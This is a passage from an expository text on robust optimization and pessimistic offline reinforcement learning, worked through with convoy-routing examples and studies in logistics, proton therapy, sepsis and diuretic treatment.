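A small change to the set can lead to a different plan. If the planner drops the fuel shortage, the max-min choice is the river, with a worst result of 74. If it drops the flood instead, the max-min choice is the mountain pass, with a worst result of 80.

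The simplest set is a list of scenarios, such as the travel times recorded on each past day. Lists are easy to explain but hard to compute with. Fairbrother and colleagues note that such lists make all but trivial problems of choosing routes or assignments NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. Planners therefore often use sets with a simpler shape.

An interval set gives each uncertain quantity a range. Suppose a route has ten legs that normally take 300 minutes in total, and each leg may run up to 20 minutes late. In the worst case, every leg runs 20 minutes late and the trip takes 500 minutes. The problem is easy to solve because the planner replaces each leg's time with its upper limit and looks for the quickest route as usual. The ranges can come from the extremes of past records, but a plan for 500 minutes protects against ten full delays on one trip,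 which may never have happened. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) says the most robust choice is a set that contains the full range of every quantity, but it also describes smaller sets that still leave a constraint "almost never" violated.

An ellipsoid allows one leg to be very late or several to be moderately late, but not all of them to be very late together. The planned time is the normal time plus Ω times the square root of the sum of the squared maximum delays, where Ω sets the size of the ellipsoid. For the ten legs, this is 300 + 63Ω minutes. If the delays are independent and average zero, the chance of staying within the planned time is at least 1 − exp(−Ω²/2). *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) includes this result in its survey. An Ω of 2.2 gives about 440 minutes, with at most a 9% chance of an overrun. The worst case inside this ellipsoid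 delays every leg by 14 minutes. The square root makes the problem harder to solve than an ordinary route search, but commercial solvers can handle it at moderate sizes.

### A budget for how much goes wrong at once

In 2003, Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim introduced an uncertainty set that limits how many things can go wrong together. The planner chooses a budget Γ (gamma), the number of full delays to protect against. The worst case puts these delays on the legs where they can be longest. With a budget of 7, the ten-leg trip has a planned time of 300 + 7 × 20 = 440 minutes.

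Bertsimas and Sim also showed how the budget, Γ, limits the chance of overrunning the planned time. For n legs whose delays are independent and symmetric, that chance is at most exp(−Γ²/2n). Symmetric means that a leg is as likely to run early by a given amount as to run late by the same amount. With ten legs and a budget of 7, the limit is exp(−49/20), or about 9%.

| Full delays protected against | Planned time (minutes) | Chance of an overrun, at most |
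|---|---|---|
| 3 | 360 | 64% |
| 5 | 400 | 29% |
| 7 | 440 | 9% |
| 8 | 460 | 4% |
| 10 | 500 | 0% |

The true chance is usually lower. If each of the ten legs independently has an equal chance of running exactly 20 minutes early or 20 minutes late, the trip exceeds 440 minutes only when at least nine legs are late. The probability of that is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%.

Longer routes also need a proportionally smaller allowance for lateness, because independent delays and early arrivals tend to cancel out. A route with 100 legs needs a budget of only 22 full delays for the same 9%, so the allowance falls from 70% of the largest possible total delay to 22%.

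The method is popular partly because it is easy to solve. The planner picks a threshold t, assigns each leg its normal time plus any part of its possible delay above t, finds the quickest route using these times, and adds Γ × t to the total. The robust route is the one with the lowest total over all thresholds. The planner only needs to try zero and each leg's maximum delay as thresholds. As *An Experimental Comparison of Uncertainty Sets for Robust Shortest Path Problems* (2017) explains, the number of ordinary route problems to solve therefore grows only in proportion to the number of legs in the network.

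The 9% guarantee fails if one cause delays many legs together. Suppose floods come one day in five and make all ten legs 20 minutes late. The trip takes 500 minutes on those days, so the chance of an overrun is at least 20%. In an extreme case, all ten legs could be 20 minutes late or all ten 20 minutes early, with equal probability. Each leg alone would behave as it did in the independent case, but the convoy would overrun half the time. The planner cannot detect this from records of single legs, so it needs records of whole trips.

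Shared delays are common on real roads. *Service Time Window Design in Last-Mile Delivery* (Hosseini, Rostami and Araghi, 2025) cites an estimate that ignoring the correlation between road segments can understate the variance of travel time by up to 75%. At that upper limit, the standard deviation would appear to be half its true size.

One remedy is to apply the budget to causes of delay rather than to individual legs. Suppose the 300-minute route runs through a single valley, and another route takes 330 minutes but has five of its ten legs in each of two valleys. If at most one valley floods, the first route's worst case is 500 minutes and the second's is 430. With a budget of seven late legs, the first route would have looked better, with a worst case of 440 minutes against 470. The planner can identify the second route's advantage only if the uncertainty set records which legs would flood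 together.

Fairbrother and colleagues write that, after more than 20 years of research on budget sets, how to build them from data in a principled way is "largely unknown". Their method starts from a list of recorded scenarios and finds a budget set of similar shape. It calculates how much the records must be scaled up to cover the budget set (α) and how much the budget set must be scaled up to cover the records (β). The plan's worst cost over the records is then at most α × β times the lowest worst cost that any plan could achieve. In one of their examples, the factors are 1.18 and 1.32, so the plan's worst cost is at most 56% above that minimum. Calculating α exactly is NP-hard, but quick approximate methods found sets with guarantees close to the best possible. The guarantee covers only the recorded scenarios, so the plan could cost more in a flood worse than any on record.

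A simple check is to build the set from some of the records and count overruns in the rest. With records of 400 past trips on the coast road, the planner could use 300 to set the budget and test it on the other 100. If 20 of those 100 trips overran under a plan with a stated overrun risk of at most 9%, the delays are probably not independent.

### Sets of probability distributions

Robust optimization can also protect against errors in the probabilities. In distributionally robust optimization, the planner considers a set of plausible probability distributions, finds each plan's average result under the distribution that is worst for that plan, and picks the plan with the best such average. This approach falls between trusting one distribution and using no probabilities.

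Some of these sets are defined by a few summary statistics. Suppose daily demand lies between 0 and 20 units, has a mean of 10, and differs from the mean by at most 4 on average. If costs rise ever faster as demand moves away from what the planner expected, the worst distribution gives a 20% chance of 0, a 20% chance of 20, and a 60% chance of 10. Because the planner can find such a distribution without searching through all the others, the problem becomes an ordinary optimization.

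A Wasserstein ball instead contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the past records. The distance is the smallest average amount by which the records must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose 20 past trips all met a deadline of 440 minutes, and the two slowest took 430 and 420 minutes. A planner that relied only on the records would put the chance of missing the deadline at zero. Moving the two slowest trips up to the deadline adds 10 minutes to one and 20 to the other, an average of 1.5 minutes over the 20 trips. So with a radius of 1.5 minutes, the worst distribution has a 10% chance of a trip taking the full 440 minutes. If each minute of delay adds at most a fixed amount to the cost, the worst average cost is at most the recorded average plus that amount times the radius.

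The planner can choose the radius by cross-validation. It sets aside part of the records, makes plans from the rest with several radii, and keeps the radius whose plans do best on the part it set aside. More records generally justify a smaller radius. The penalties for thin data used in learning from past records follow a similar logic.

### The price of robustness in logistics

The price of robustness is the performance lost under normal conditions by choosing a robust plan. By raw score, the mountain pass delivers 95 pallets in normal conditions and the coast road 80, a difference of 15. In a flood, the coast road delivers 60 more than the pass. But the pass's raw score is too high. With corrected scores, the best route in normal conditions is the river, with 84 pallets, so the price of robustness is only 4. A planner that compares its robust plan with a nominal plan that ranked first because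 its score was inflated will overstate this price and may persuade the user to accept too much risk.

*Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (Kilb, Bienstock and Newman, 2026) studies relief for Typhoon Noru, which struck the Philippines in September 2022, using forecasts from before landfall. It handles two decisions differently. One is when to ship water from the United States, which took 24 hours. Weather centers publish probabilities for a storm's track, so the planner could average over five landfall zones to make this decision. Sending the water 25 hours before landfall scored 96, where lower is better, against 97 at 13 hours and 98 at one hour. These scores are very close, and they count one hour of delay as equal to one percentage point of unmet demand, a choice that people would have to make.

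Nobody had comparable probabilities for which roads would fail, because failure depends on local rainfall, drainage, debris and the condition of each road. Kilb and colleagues used an iterative robust method for deliveries from the regional depots. The planner first routes the trucks as if every road will stay open. A simulated adversary with a limited capacity for disruption then raises the penalty for using the roads that carry the most trucks, and the planner routes the trucks again. After three rounds, the traffic had spread out.

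| Truck trips | Ordinary plan | Robust plan |
|---|---|---|
| Busiest single road link | 31 | 22 |
| Three busiest links together | 88 | 59 |
| Central corridor | 109 | 38 |
| Western corridor | 1 | 25 |
| Eastern corridor | 18 | 61 |

The robust plan delivered more slowly at first, but both plans completed about 90% of deliveries within 350 to 400 minutes. The slowdown was small because the region had good alternative roads, and it would be larger where there are few. The robust plan reduced exposure, but the study did not test how many deliveries each plan would lose if roads closed. Kilb and colleagues argue that a failure on the central highway would leave the eastern corridor open. That is plausible for a collapsed bridge, but a storm could flood both, just as one flood could delay all ten legs.

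In *The Distributionally Robust Cyclic Inventory Routing Problem*, Jia, Schrotenboer and colleagues (2026) planned deliveries of car parts in Shanghai from SAIC Volkswagen to two groups of retailers, one of 9 and one of 12. They used 259 days of orders to estimate each retailer's range of demand, average demand and typical deviation, then tested the plans on the next 28 days. The plan with the most freedom to vary its routes and delivery days cut transport costs by 28% for one group and 37% for the other, compared with the company's manual routes. A plan that had to follow the same route on every delivery day cost 19% more than the manual routes for the larger group, because the solver could not find a good version of it in the time allowed.

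These savings do not measure the value of robustness, because the study compared the robust plan with manual routes and not with an optimized plan that ignored uncertainty. They also exclude the costs of holding stock and running short. Jia and colleagues capped daily demand at 20 units because only 0.65% of the recorded values were higher. The highest was 60 units, more than the 48 that one vehicle could carry, so neither the uncertainty set nor the test included the days on which a robust plan would matter most.

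Hosseini and colleagues measured what carriers give up for extra reliability in home delivery. A carrier promises each customer a time window, and the planner chooses the route and the windows together. The ordinary version of the planning model assumes the distribution of travel times is known, while a distributionally robust version uses only the average travel times and how the times vary together. The researchers used both versions to plan routes for up to 50 customers, then tested the plans on 1,000 new sets of travel times.

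| Raising the promised reliability from 90% to 95% | Missed windows | Window length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary version | about 50% fewer | 19% longer |
| Robust version | about 95% fewer | 48% longer |

The difference in window length follows from the formulas. If arrival times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the ordinary version extends the window by 16 minutes on each side of the expected arrival for 90% reliability and by 20 minutes for 95%. The robust version needs 21 and 30 minutes because it must allow for every distribution with that standard deviation, including ones with many extreme delays. It always kept missed windows within the target rate, while the ordinary version sometimes exceeded it. But the test drew new travel times from the same normal distribution used for planning, so it shows the robust version's main drawback, longer windows, better than its main benefit,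 protection when the distribution is different.

Over a series of deliveries, a steadier route can sometimes be faster on average. *Robust Route Planning for Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2025) shows that a robot reaches a given customer sooner, on average, whenever the expected delay avoided up to that point exceeds the extra travel time. If each leg of the steadier route adds 2 minutes of travel but avoids 3 minutes of expected delay, the tenth customer gets the delivery 10 minutes earlier on average.

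### Robust planning in proton therapy

Hospitals that treat cancer with protons routinely use robust optimization. A proton beam releases most of its energy just before it stops, so a small error in the predicted depth can leave part of a tumor untreated or damage healthy tissue behind it. Planners commonly allow for a depth error of about 3.5%, which is 7 millimeters at 20 centimeters, and for the patient lying a few millimeters out of position. The software calculates the dose for about a dozen combinations of these errors and adjusts the beams to improve the worst result. Albin Fredriksson, Anders Forsgren and Björn Hårdemark published a minimax version of this method in 2011, and commercial planning systems now include robust optimization.

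The set of scenarios is easier to justify in radiotherapy than for a convoy, because the same few physical errors recur in every patient and clinics can measure them. Planning for these errors usually means a somewhat higher dose to healthy tissue near the tumor. The usual scenarios do not cover changes in the patient's body over weeks of treatment, such as weight loss or a shrinking tumor, so clinics repeat the scans and revise the plan when needed.

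### Are robust plans too cautious?

The convoy example partly supports the criticism that robust plans are too cautious. The coast road delivers 4 more pallets than the river in a fuel shortage, but 8 fewer in normal conditions and 4 fewer in a flood. It delivers more on average only if a fuel shortage is more likely than not. A user who thinks a shortage is less likely than that, and who doesn't need to guarantee a minimum delivery, would do better with the river.

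*Strategic Decision-Making Under Uncertainty through Bi-Level Game Theory and Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) found a similar weakness in a simulated logistics network. As uncertainty grew, costs rose fastest under the classic robust plan, and its service level fell to 86%, the lowest of the three methods compared. The distributionally robust plan kept costs steadier and service higher. The classic plan's poor service is odd because the plan was meant to guard against bad conditions, but it may have guarded against high costs rather than missed deliveries. Whatever the reason, the result counts against protecting a plan from extreme conditions when the records are good enough to narrow the range of conditions it must cover.

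Uncertainty sets based on data are less cautious, but they help only when the future differs from the past. *Asymptotically Optimal Distributionally Robust Solutions through Forecasting and Operations Decentralization* (2024) compared stock levels from a tuned robust method with levels that minimized the average cost over past records. When the correlation in the test data was at least 0.5 lower than in the past records, the robust levels were more likely to cost less. When it had changed by between −0.1 and 0.3, the levels that minimized past average cost did better.

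The shape of the uncertainty set matters as well as its size. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives an inventory example in which two common sets lead to conflicting advice on how to make a plan more robust. One set penalizes the spread of costs, so its plan reduces the chance of very high costs but raises the average. The other penalizes the gap between the average cost and the lowest possible cost. By the first set's measure, the second set's plan is less robust than a plan that ignores uncertainty. The price of robustness was also high in this example, and the paper suggests changing the system instead, such as by arranging for suppliers to take back unsold stock.

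Plans can also be too cautious when they protect each part against its own worst case, even though those cases cannot occur together. If a storm can hit the northern depot or the southern one but not both, a plan that reserves spare trucks for each wastes half of them. *The Benefit of Uncertainty Coupling in Robust and Adaptive Robust Optimization* (2023) studies uncertainty sets that link the parts. Kilb and colleagues describe such sets as a way to make robust plans less conservative.

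Adjustable plans often further reduce the performance given up for robustness. A static plan fixes every decision at the start, while an adjustable plan leaves some until more is known. *Optimization under Uncertainty in the Era of Big Data and Deep Learning* (2019), a review, reports that adjustable plans are typically less conservative. Suppose the coast road and the river divide at a town along the way, and the convoy will know by then whether fuel is short. It can take the coast road in a shortage and the river in normal conditions or a flood.

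| Plan | Normal conditions | Flood | Fuel shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast road, fixed | 80 | 70 | 72 |
| River, fixed | 88 | 74 | 68 |
| Decide at the town | 88 | 74 | 72 |

The adjustable plan has a worst result of 72, better than either fixed route, and does no worse than the river route in normal conditions. Its largest regret is 8, also lower than either fixed route's. These advantages assume that waiting with both routes open doesn't reduce the number of pallets delivered. If it reduced deliveries by more than 2 pallets, the plan's worst result would fall below the coast road's 70.

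The plan also depends on the convoy hearing of the shortage before it reaches the town. Otherwise, it would take the river and deliver 68. *Exact Methods for Solving k-Delete Recoverable Robust 0-1 Problems Under Budgeted Uncertainty* (2026) studied this kind of loss in plans that let the user drop a limited number of items once costs are clearer. The option to drop items reduced costs substantially, and the savings appeared to grow with the number of items. When the option turned out to be unavailable, the extra cost was moderate.

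Adjustable plans suit relief work because much becomes known only after the disaster. *Evacuation Planning for Disaster Preparedness* (2026) describes a plan that sets shelters, evacuation routes and supply trailer locations in advance, then redistributes supplies once the number of evacuees is known. In a case study on the Sioux Falls road network, redistribution helped most when trailers were scarce. Assigning routes centrally also improved the balance between unmet demand and evacuation time, mainly by making the evacuation faster. *A robust approach to food aid supply chains* (2023) applies the same idea to uncertain food prices, leaving some decisions until part of the uncertainty has passed.

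The criticism that robust optimization is too cautious applies most to fixed plans that must hold under a wide range of conditions. It applies less when the planner has good records, knows which events can occur together and can leave some decisions open.

### What the user has to know about the set

*Position Paper* (2026) discusses how to check the robustness of plans that an optimizer has already produced. It points out that operators want to know whether a plan is safe to carry out, how likely it is to fail, and what to do if it is brittle, as well as whether it is optimal. A worst-case score, such as 70 pallets, is not enough to answer these questions.

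If the planner recommends the coast road, it should say plainly that the plan covers normal conditions, a flood or a fuel shortage, but not a flood and a shortage together. It should also say where this set of conditions came from. "Dispatchers listed every disruption of the past ten years" is more useful than "robust to disruption" because the user can judge whether ten years is long enough. If the set came from data, the user needs to know how many records it used and whether anyone removed extreme values, as in the Shanghai study. If the planner uses a budget set and reports a 9% risk, it should also state that the figure assumes delays are independent.

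The planner should report what the robust plan gives up compared with the best realistic alternative. The coast road delivers 8 fewer pallets than the river in normal conditions, or 4 fewer by the corrected scores, and guarantees 2 more in the worst case. The planner should also tell the user that it would recommend the river if a fuel shortage were not a serious possibility, since a local commander may well know whether it is.

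Finally, the planner should name the nearest conditions outside the set, such as a flood deeper than the simulated one or a flood during a fuel shortage. The set includes the flood and the fuel shortage separately but not together, so the guarantee of 70 pallets would not apply on a day when both happened.

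## Pessimism: planning from past records, with cases from medicine

Robust optimization protects a plan against conditions listed in advance. In medicine, the effect of the treatment itself is often a larger source of uncertainty, because few patients in a similar state have ever had it. Hospitals hold records of millions of treatment decisions, but a planner can't experiment on patients with a new policy, so it has to learn one from past records alone. Researchers call this offline reinforcement learning. The main safeguard is pessimism, which means scoring each action by a low estimate of its value, and by a lower one where there are fewer data.

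### When the best average comes from one patient

Suppose 400 patients had treatment A and 80% of them recovered, while a single patient had treatment B and recovered. Treatment B has the higher average recovery rate, 100%, so a planner that maximizes the average recommends it. Data from more patients on treatment A would not correct this mistake, because the uncertainty comes from having only one patient on treatment B.

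Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the odds for a similar case. One action has a true average of 1 and the other 0, and single results for each have a standard deviation of 1. The records contain one result for the worse action, and the rest are for the better action. A planner that picks the action with the higher recorded average then picks the worse one at least 7.5% of the time, however many records there are. With a long record of the better action, the figure is about 16%, the chance that one result is at least a standard deviation above its average.

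The mistake becomes much more likely when there are several rarely tried actions. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the best action always gives a reward of 0.5, and each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. If the records contain one trial of each of ten inferior actions, the probability that at least one gave a reward of 1 is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%. When that happens, the planner picks such an action and predicts a reward of 1, although its true average is 0.25.

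This is the optimizer's curse with unequal noise, the same effect that favored the mountain pass with its four trips. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call it spurious correlation. The planner derives its estimates and its policy from the same records, so the policy tends to lead where the estimates are too high. Long treatments make this worse. A policy covers every combination of a patient's condition and a possible action, and even a large hospital database has only one or two patients for many of them.

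### Ranking actions by a low estimate

The lower-confidence-bound rule subtracts a penalty from each action's average and picks the action with the highest remaining score:

low estimate = recorded average − c / √(number of records).

The constant c sets how cautious the planner is. For results between 0 and 1, Rashidinejad and colleagues use a penalty of √(ln(2A/δ) / 2N), where A is the number of actions, N is the number of records of this action, and δ is the largest accepted chance that any action's true average differs from its recorded average by more than the penalty. With two treatments and a δ of 5%, the penalty is 0.07 for treatment A, which has 400 patients, and 1.48 for treatment B, which has one. Treatment A's low estimate is therefore 73%, and treatment B's is below zero.

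A short argument shows why the rule works. Suppose every true average lies within its penalty of the recorded average. Then

true value of the best action
≤ its recorded average + its penalty
= its low estimate + 2 × its penalty
≤ the chosen action's low estimate + 2 × the best action's penalty
≤ the chosen action's true value + 2 × the best action's penalty.

The third step holds because the planner chose the action with the highest low estimate. So the planner loses at most twice the penalty on the best action. This bound does not depend on the number of records of inferior actions, and a treatment can no longer mislead the planner merely because only one patient received it.

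In the convoy example, let the penalty be 40 divided by the square root of the number of past trips.

| Route | Score in normal conditions | Past trips | Penalty | Low estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coast road | 80 | 400 | 2 | 78 |
| Rail | 84 | 100 | 4 | 80 |
| River | 88 | 16 | 10 | 78 |
| Mountain pass | 95 | 4 | 20 | 75 |

Rail now ranks first, and the mountain pass drops from first to last. If deliveries vary from trip to trip with a standard deviation of 20 pallets, as in the earlier shrinkage example, this penalty equals two standard errors. If rail is the best route, the planner loses nothing. If the river is best, the planner loses at most 20 pallets, and if the pass is best, at most 40. These limits assume that all four true averages lie within their penalties of the recorded averages, which happens about 83% of the time when errors are independent and normally distributed.

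The choice depends on the constant.

| Constant | Coast road | Rail | River | Mountain pass | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 84 | 88 | 95 | Mountain pass |
| 20 | 79 | 82 | 83 | 85 | Mountain pass |
| 40 | 78 | 80 | 78 | 75 | Rail |
| 80 | 76 | 76 | 68 | 55 | Coast road or rail |
| 100 | 75 | 74 | 63 | 45 | Coast road |

The pass ranks first for any constant below 27.5, rail for constants between 27.5 and 80, and the coast road for constants above 80. The river never ranks first, although it did under shrinkage, with 84.0 pallets. Shrinkage estimates a route's average delivery, while the low estimate is close to the lowest average the route could plausibly have. With only 16 trips on record, the river's true average could plausibly be well below its recorded 88.

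Someone therefore has to justify the constant. A formula that Chen and colleagues use, scaled to this example with a δ of 5%, gives a constant of about 68, so rail would still win, by 77.2 to 76.6. A planner that used a single standard error would recommend the pass instead. The user learns more from a report that rail wins over the whole range from 27.5 to 80 than from one low estimate of 80.

Choosing the constant also requires a judgment about the people who made the records. Rashidinejad and colleagues point out that with a very large penalty the rule picks the most-tried action, and with no penalty it picks the action with the best average. If past decision-makers chose the best action more than half the time, copying their most common choice works very well, and the expected loss shrinks exponentially as records accumulate. If they chose it less often, copying them can fail completely.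 For a single repeated choice like the convoy's, no single constant is best in both cases. But when the right action depends on the situation, as it does with patients, Rashidinejad and colleagues prove that one penalty gives close to the best possible result for records of any quality.

None of this protects the convoy against a flood. The low estimate of 80 pallets for rail accounts only for uncertainty about its average in normal conditions, but rail delivers 60 pallets in a flood.

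### From one choice to a course of treatment

A patient in intensive care needs a series of decisions, each of which changes the patient's condition before the next. Jin and colleagues extend the rule to sequences by working backward from the last decision. For each condition and action, the planner

1. estimates the immediate reward plus the value of the condition that is likely to follow,
2. subtracts a penalty that is larger where there are fewer records,
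3. picks the action with the highest result, and uses that result as the value of the condition when it moves back one step.

Because the values pass backward, a penalty late in the treatment also counts against the early decisions that lead there. Suppose two drugs are equally common as a first treatment, so each has a penalty of 2. Drug A leads to a condition that doctors have treated many times, where the best follow-up scores 70 with a penalty of 2. Drug B leads to a rare condition, where the best follow-up scores 90 with a penalty of 30. If the first step brings no reward of its own, a planner using the averages would choose drug B, 90 to 70, but one using the low estimates would choose drug A, 66 to 58.

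Jin and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss:

loss ≤ 2 × (sum of the penalties that the best policy would meet on its path, on average).

The penalties must be large enough that, with a stated probability, they exceed the estimation error for every condition and action at once. If they are, and the best policy takes ten steps with an average penalty of 1 per step, the planner loses at most 20, twice the total penalty.

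The proof divides the loss into three parts: how much the planner overrates its own policy, how much it underrates the best policy, and how much it loses by failing to pick the action with the highest estimate. The third part is never positive here, because the planner always picks that action. Since the penalty exceeds the estimation error, the planner never overrates any action, so the first part adds nothing to the loss. The planner can underrate an action by at most twice the penalty, and only the underrating along the best policy's path adds to the loss.

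So the records only have to cover good treatment well, which helps in medicine because doctors rarely give treatments they expect to fail. The remaining loss comes from gaps in the data about good treatment, and no method can remove it. For problems in which rewards and changes of condition depend linearly on known features, Jin and colleagues show that no other method can do better by more than a factor that depends on the number of features and steps.

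Chen and colleagues measure the coverage with a ratio. For each pair of condition and action, they divide how often it would occur under the best policy by how often it occurs in the records, then take the largest result. If the best policy would give a certain drug to a certain kind of patient in 10% of its decisions, and such cases make up 1% of the records, the ratio is at least 10. The number of records needed grows in proportion to this ratio and to the number of distinct conditions. It also grows with the cube of the effective horizon, so doubling the number of steps that matter requires about eight times as many records for the same loss.

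The theorem assumes that the records come from the real process, meaning that the next condition and the reward depend on the recorded condition and action in the same way as they will when the policy is in use. Doctors may have chosen treatments in any way, even badly, as long as the record includes every relevant factor that influenced their choices. Two of the medical cases below probably break this assumption.

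### Practical forms of pessimism

Counting records works only when there are few distinct conditions. Two patients never have exactly the same blood pressure, age and laboratory results, so practical methods need another measure of how unfamiliar a case is.

One approach trains a simulator on the records and reduces the reward wherever the simulator is unsure. MOPO, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, gives the planner a reward of

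predicted reward − λ × uncertainty,

where the uncertainty typically comes from several models trained on the same data. A planner can still choose an uncertain treatment, but only if the predicted benefit exceeds the penalty. The method has the weakness of any test that relies on disagreement, since models that share a mistake will agree on it.

MOReL, published the same year by Rahul Kidambi and colleagues, ends the simulation instead. If the models' predictions of a treatment's effect differ by more than a threshold, the simulated patient moves to a halt state with a very poor reward and stays there. The planner learns to avoid treatments that lead to unfamiliar conditions, even when the simulator predicts an excellent result afterwards. This is stricter than a penalty, which a large enough predicted benefit can outweigh, because it rules out almost every plan that crosses the threshold.

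Conservative Q-learning needs no simulator. A Q-value is the total future reward to expect after taking a given action in a given condition and following the policy from then on. Ordinary Q-learning fits these values to the records, and for actions that nobody took it has nothing to correct a value that is too high. Aviral Kumar and colleagues added a term to the training objective in 2020 that pushes down the values of actions the policy favors and, in the usual version, pushes up those of actions in the records. In the simplest version, with a separate stored value for each condition and action, each update lowers an action's value by

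α × (how often the policy picks it) / (how often it occurs in the records for that condition).

If the policy would give a drug half the time and doctors gave it 5% of the time, the penalty is 10α, compared with α if doctors also gave it half the time. This penalty depends on the share of patients given the drug, whereas the lower-confidence-bound rule uses the number of patients. A drug that 5% of patients received gets the same penalty whether that was 20 patients or 2,000, unless the developer reduces α as the data grow.

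Other methods directly restrict the policy to actions that past decision-makers were reasonably likely to take. Rashidinejad and colleagues report that these methods have tended to do better on records of near-expert decisions, while methods that use a learned simulator have tended to do better on records of more random decisions. The decisions in hospital records are usually closer to near-expert than to random.

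### Judging a policy that nobody has used

Before a hospital tries a learned policy, off-policy evaluation can estimate from past records how the policy would have performed. This is harder than the backtests described earlier, because the recorded outcomes followed from the doctors' decisions, not the policy's.

Weighted importance sampling gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment better matches the policy. At each decision, it divides the policy's probability of taking the recorded action by the doctors' probability of taking it, then multiplies these ratios over the whole stay. Suppose a policy always gives a drug, and doctors gave it half the time at each of five decisions. A patient who got it all five times has a weight of 2⁵, or 32, and every other patient has a weight of zero, so about 31 of 1,000 patients would count.

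The effective sample size expresses this loss of information as a number of patients. The formula is (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights). If one patient out of a hundred has a weight of 50 and the rest have a weight of 0.5 each, that one patient has about half the total weight in the estimate, and the effective sample size is about 4.

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used this number as a check. Loop diuretics remove excess fluid from the body, and doctors differ on when to start and stop them. The study covered 36,570 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine and grouped patients' conditions into 60 states. Lee and colleagues combined a form of the halt-state method with a restriction to actions that doctors were likely to take. They trained on data from 2015 to 2018 and evaluated on data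 from 2019.

The policy left the decision to doctors in 36 of the 60 states, where neither choice made much difference to the predicted outcome. In 22 more, it recommended what most doctors already did. In the other two, it always recommended diuretics, which doctors gave about a third of the time. For patients who passed through either of these two states, the estimated death rate fell from 3.8% to 2.2%. The effective sample size was 550 out of 2,152 patients. Over all patients in the test year, the estimated fall was from 6.2% to 5.7%, with a 95% interval that just included no change.

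The evaluation depended on leaving decisions to doctors. When Lee and colleagues removed that feature, none of the policies reached an effective sample size of even a tenth of the validation patients, which was too small to judge them from the records. A policy that stays close to current practice is easier to evaluate and less disruptive. Lee and colleagues still regard their result as a way to find policies worth testing, because the evaluation cannot correct for differences between patients that the records leave out.

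### Sepsis: from the AI Clinician to vasopressin

Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, has been the field's most prominent test case. In septic shock, its most severe form, blood pressure falls dangerously low, and doctors give fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. In 2018, Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues presented the AI Clinician, which learned from intensive-care records how to dose both. It sorted patients' conditions into 750 groups and chose among 25 combinations of doses every four hours. The researchers estimated from past records that its choices were better on average than those of doctors.

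Many studies followed, and some made large claims. One is titled *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning* (MIMIC-III is a database of past patients at a Boston hospital). Yu and Huang (2023) wrote more cautiously in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* that the field still faced a severe problem in judging how good a learned treatment was.

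The largest recent study concerns a narrower decision, when to start vasopressin in septic shock. Doctors usually treat septic shock with norepinephrine first, and guidelines suggest considering vasopressin as a second drug, but no randomized trial has established when to start it. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (the OVISS study), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. The rule determines each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin. They then tested it on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

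| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who start vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after onset of shock | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

Weighted importance sampling favored the rule. In a second analysis, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). The result was in the same direction in all three outside databases, which supports it, because a chance finding in the California records would be unlikely to recur in each.

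In other checks, the association was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps or gave each part of the reward the same weight. When they put slightly less weight on distant rewards, the odds ratio was 0.91, and its interval included no effect. Such changes could weaken a real benefit without eliminating it, but a doctor has no reason to think that one-hour steps and the original weights are the correct choices.

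Another concern is how far the rule departs from practice. It would start vasopressin in nearly three times as many patients as doctors did. Among patients for whom both the rule and the doctors chose vasopressin at some point, the timing matched to the hour in only 14%. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a website about intensive-care research, notes that the learning method could, without penalty, select actions that no doctor had taken in a given condition. The method therefore lacked the safeguard of pessimism. The review also questions the reward, which gave one point for each hour of survival and subtracted 20 for death. Ignoring the smaller rewards, a patient who left intensive care after 24 hours scored the same as one who died there after 44.

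The records also lacked some of what doctors knew, such as the source of the infection and when it was brought under control. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it was linked to both following the rule and survival by a risk ratio of about 1.46. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, consider this only moderate protection against such factors and add antibiotics to the list of what was missing. They also compare the result with randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, in which patients given the drugs had 0.95 times the risk of death of other patients (interval 0.87 to 1.04). The trials did not test this rule, and odds ratios are further from 1 than risk ratios when deaths are common, but an effect larger than trials have found is still a reason for caution.

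Kalimouttou and colleagues did not test the rule on new patients, and they call for randomized trials before anyone uses it at the bedside. This is typical of the field. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) reviewed 50 studies of offline reinforcement learning in healthcare from 2016 to 2026. Only three included a prospective trial in humans. Two more used a simulated environment, and the other 45 relied entirely on past records.

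### Insulin: when the records themselves are distorted

Doctors act at irregular times, within minutes if a patient gets worse and perhaps not for hours if the patient is stable. Most learning methods are designed for decisions at regular intervals, so researchers usually divide the records into equal windows and average the data in each one, which they call binning. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 had changed the timing of the records by binning or a similar method. In sepsis research the usual window is four hours. Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared several window lengths and found the best overall performance and stability with one-hour and two-hour windows.

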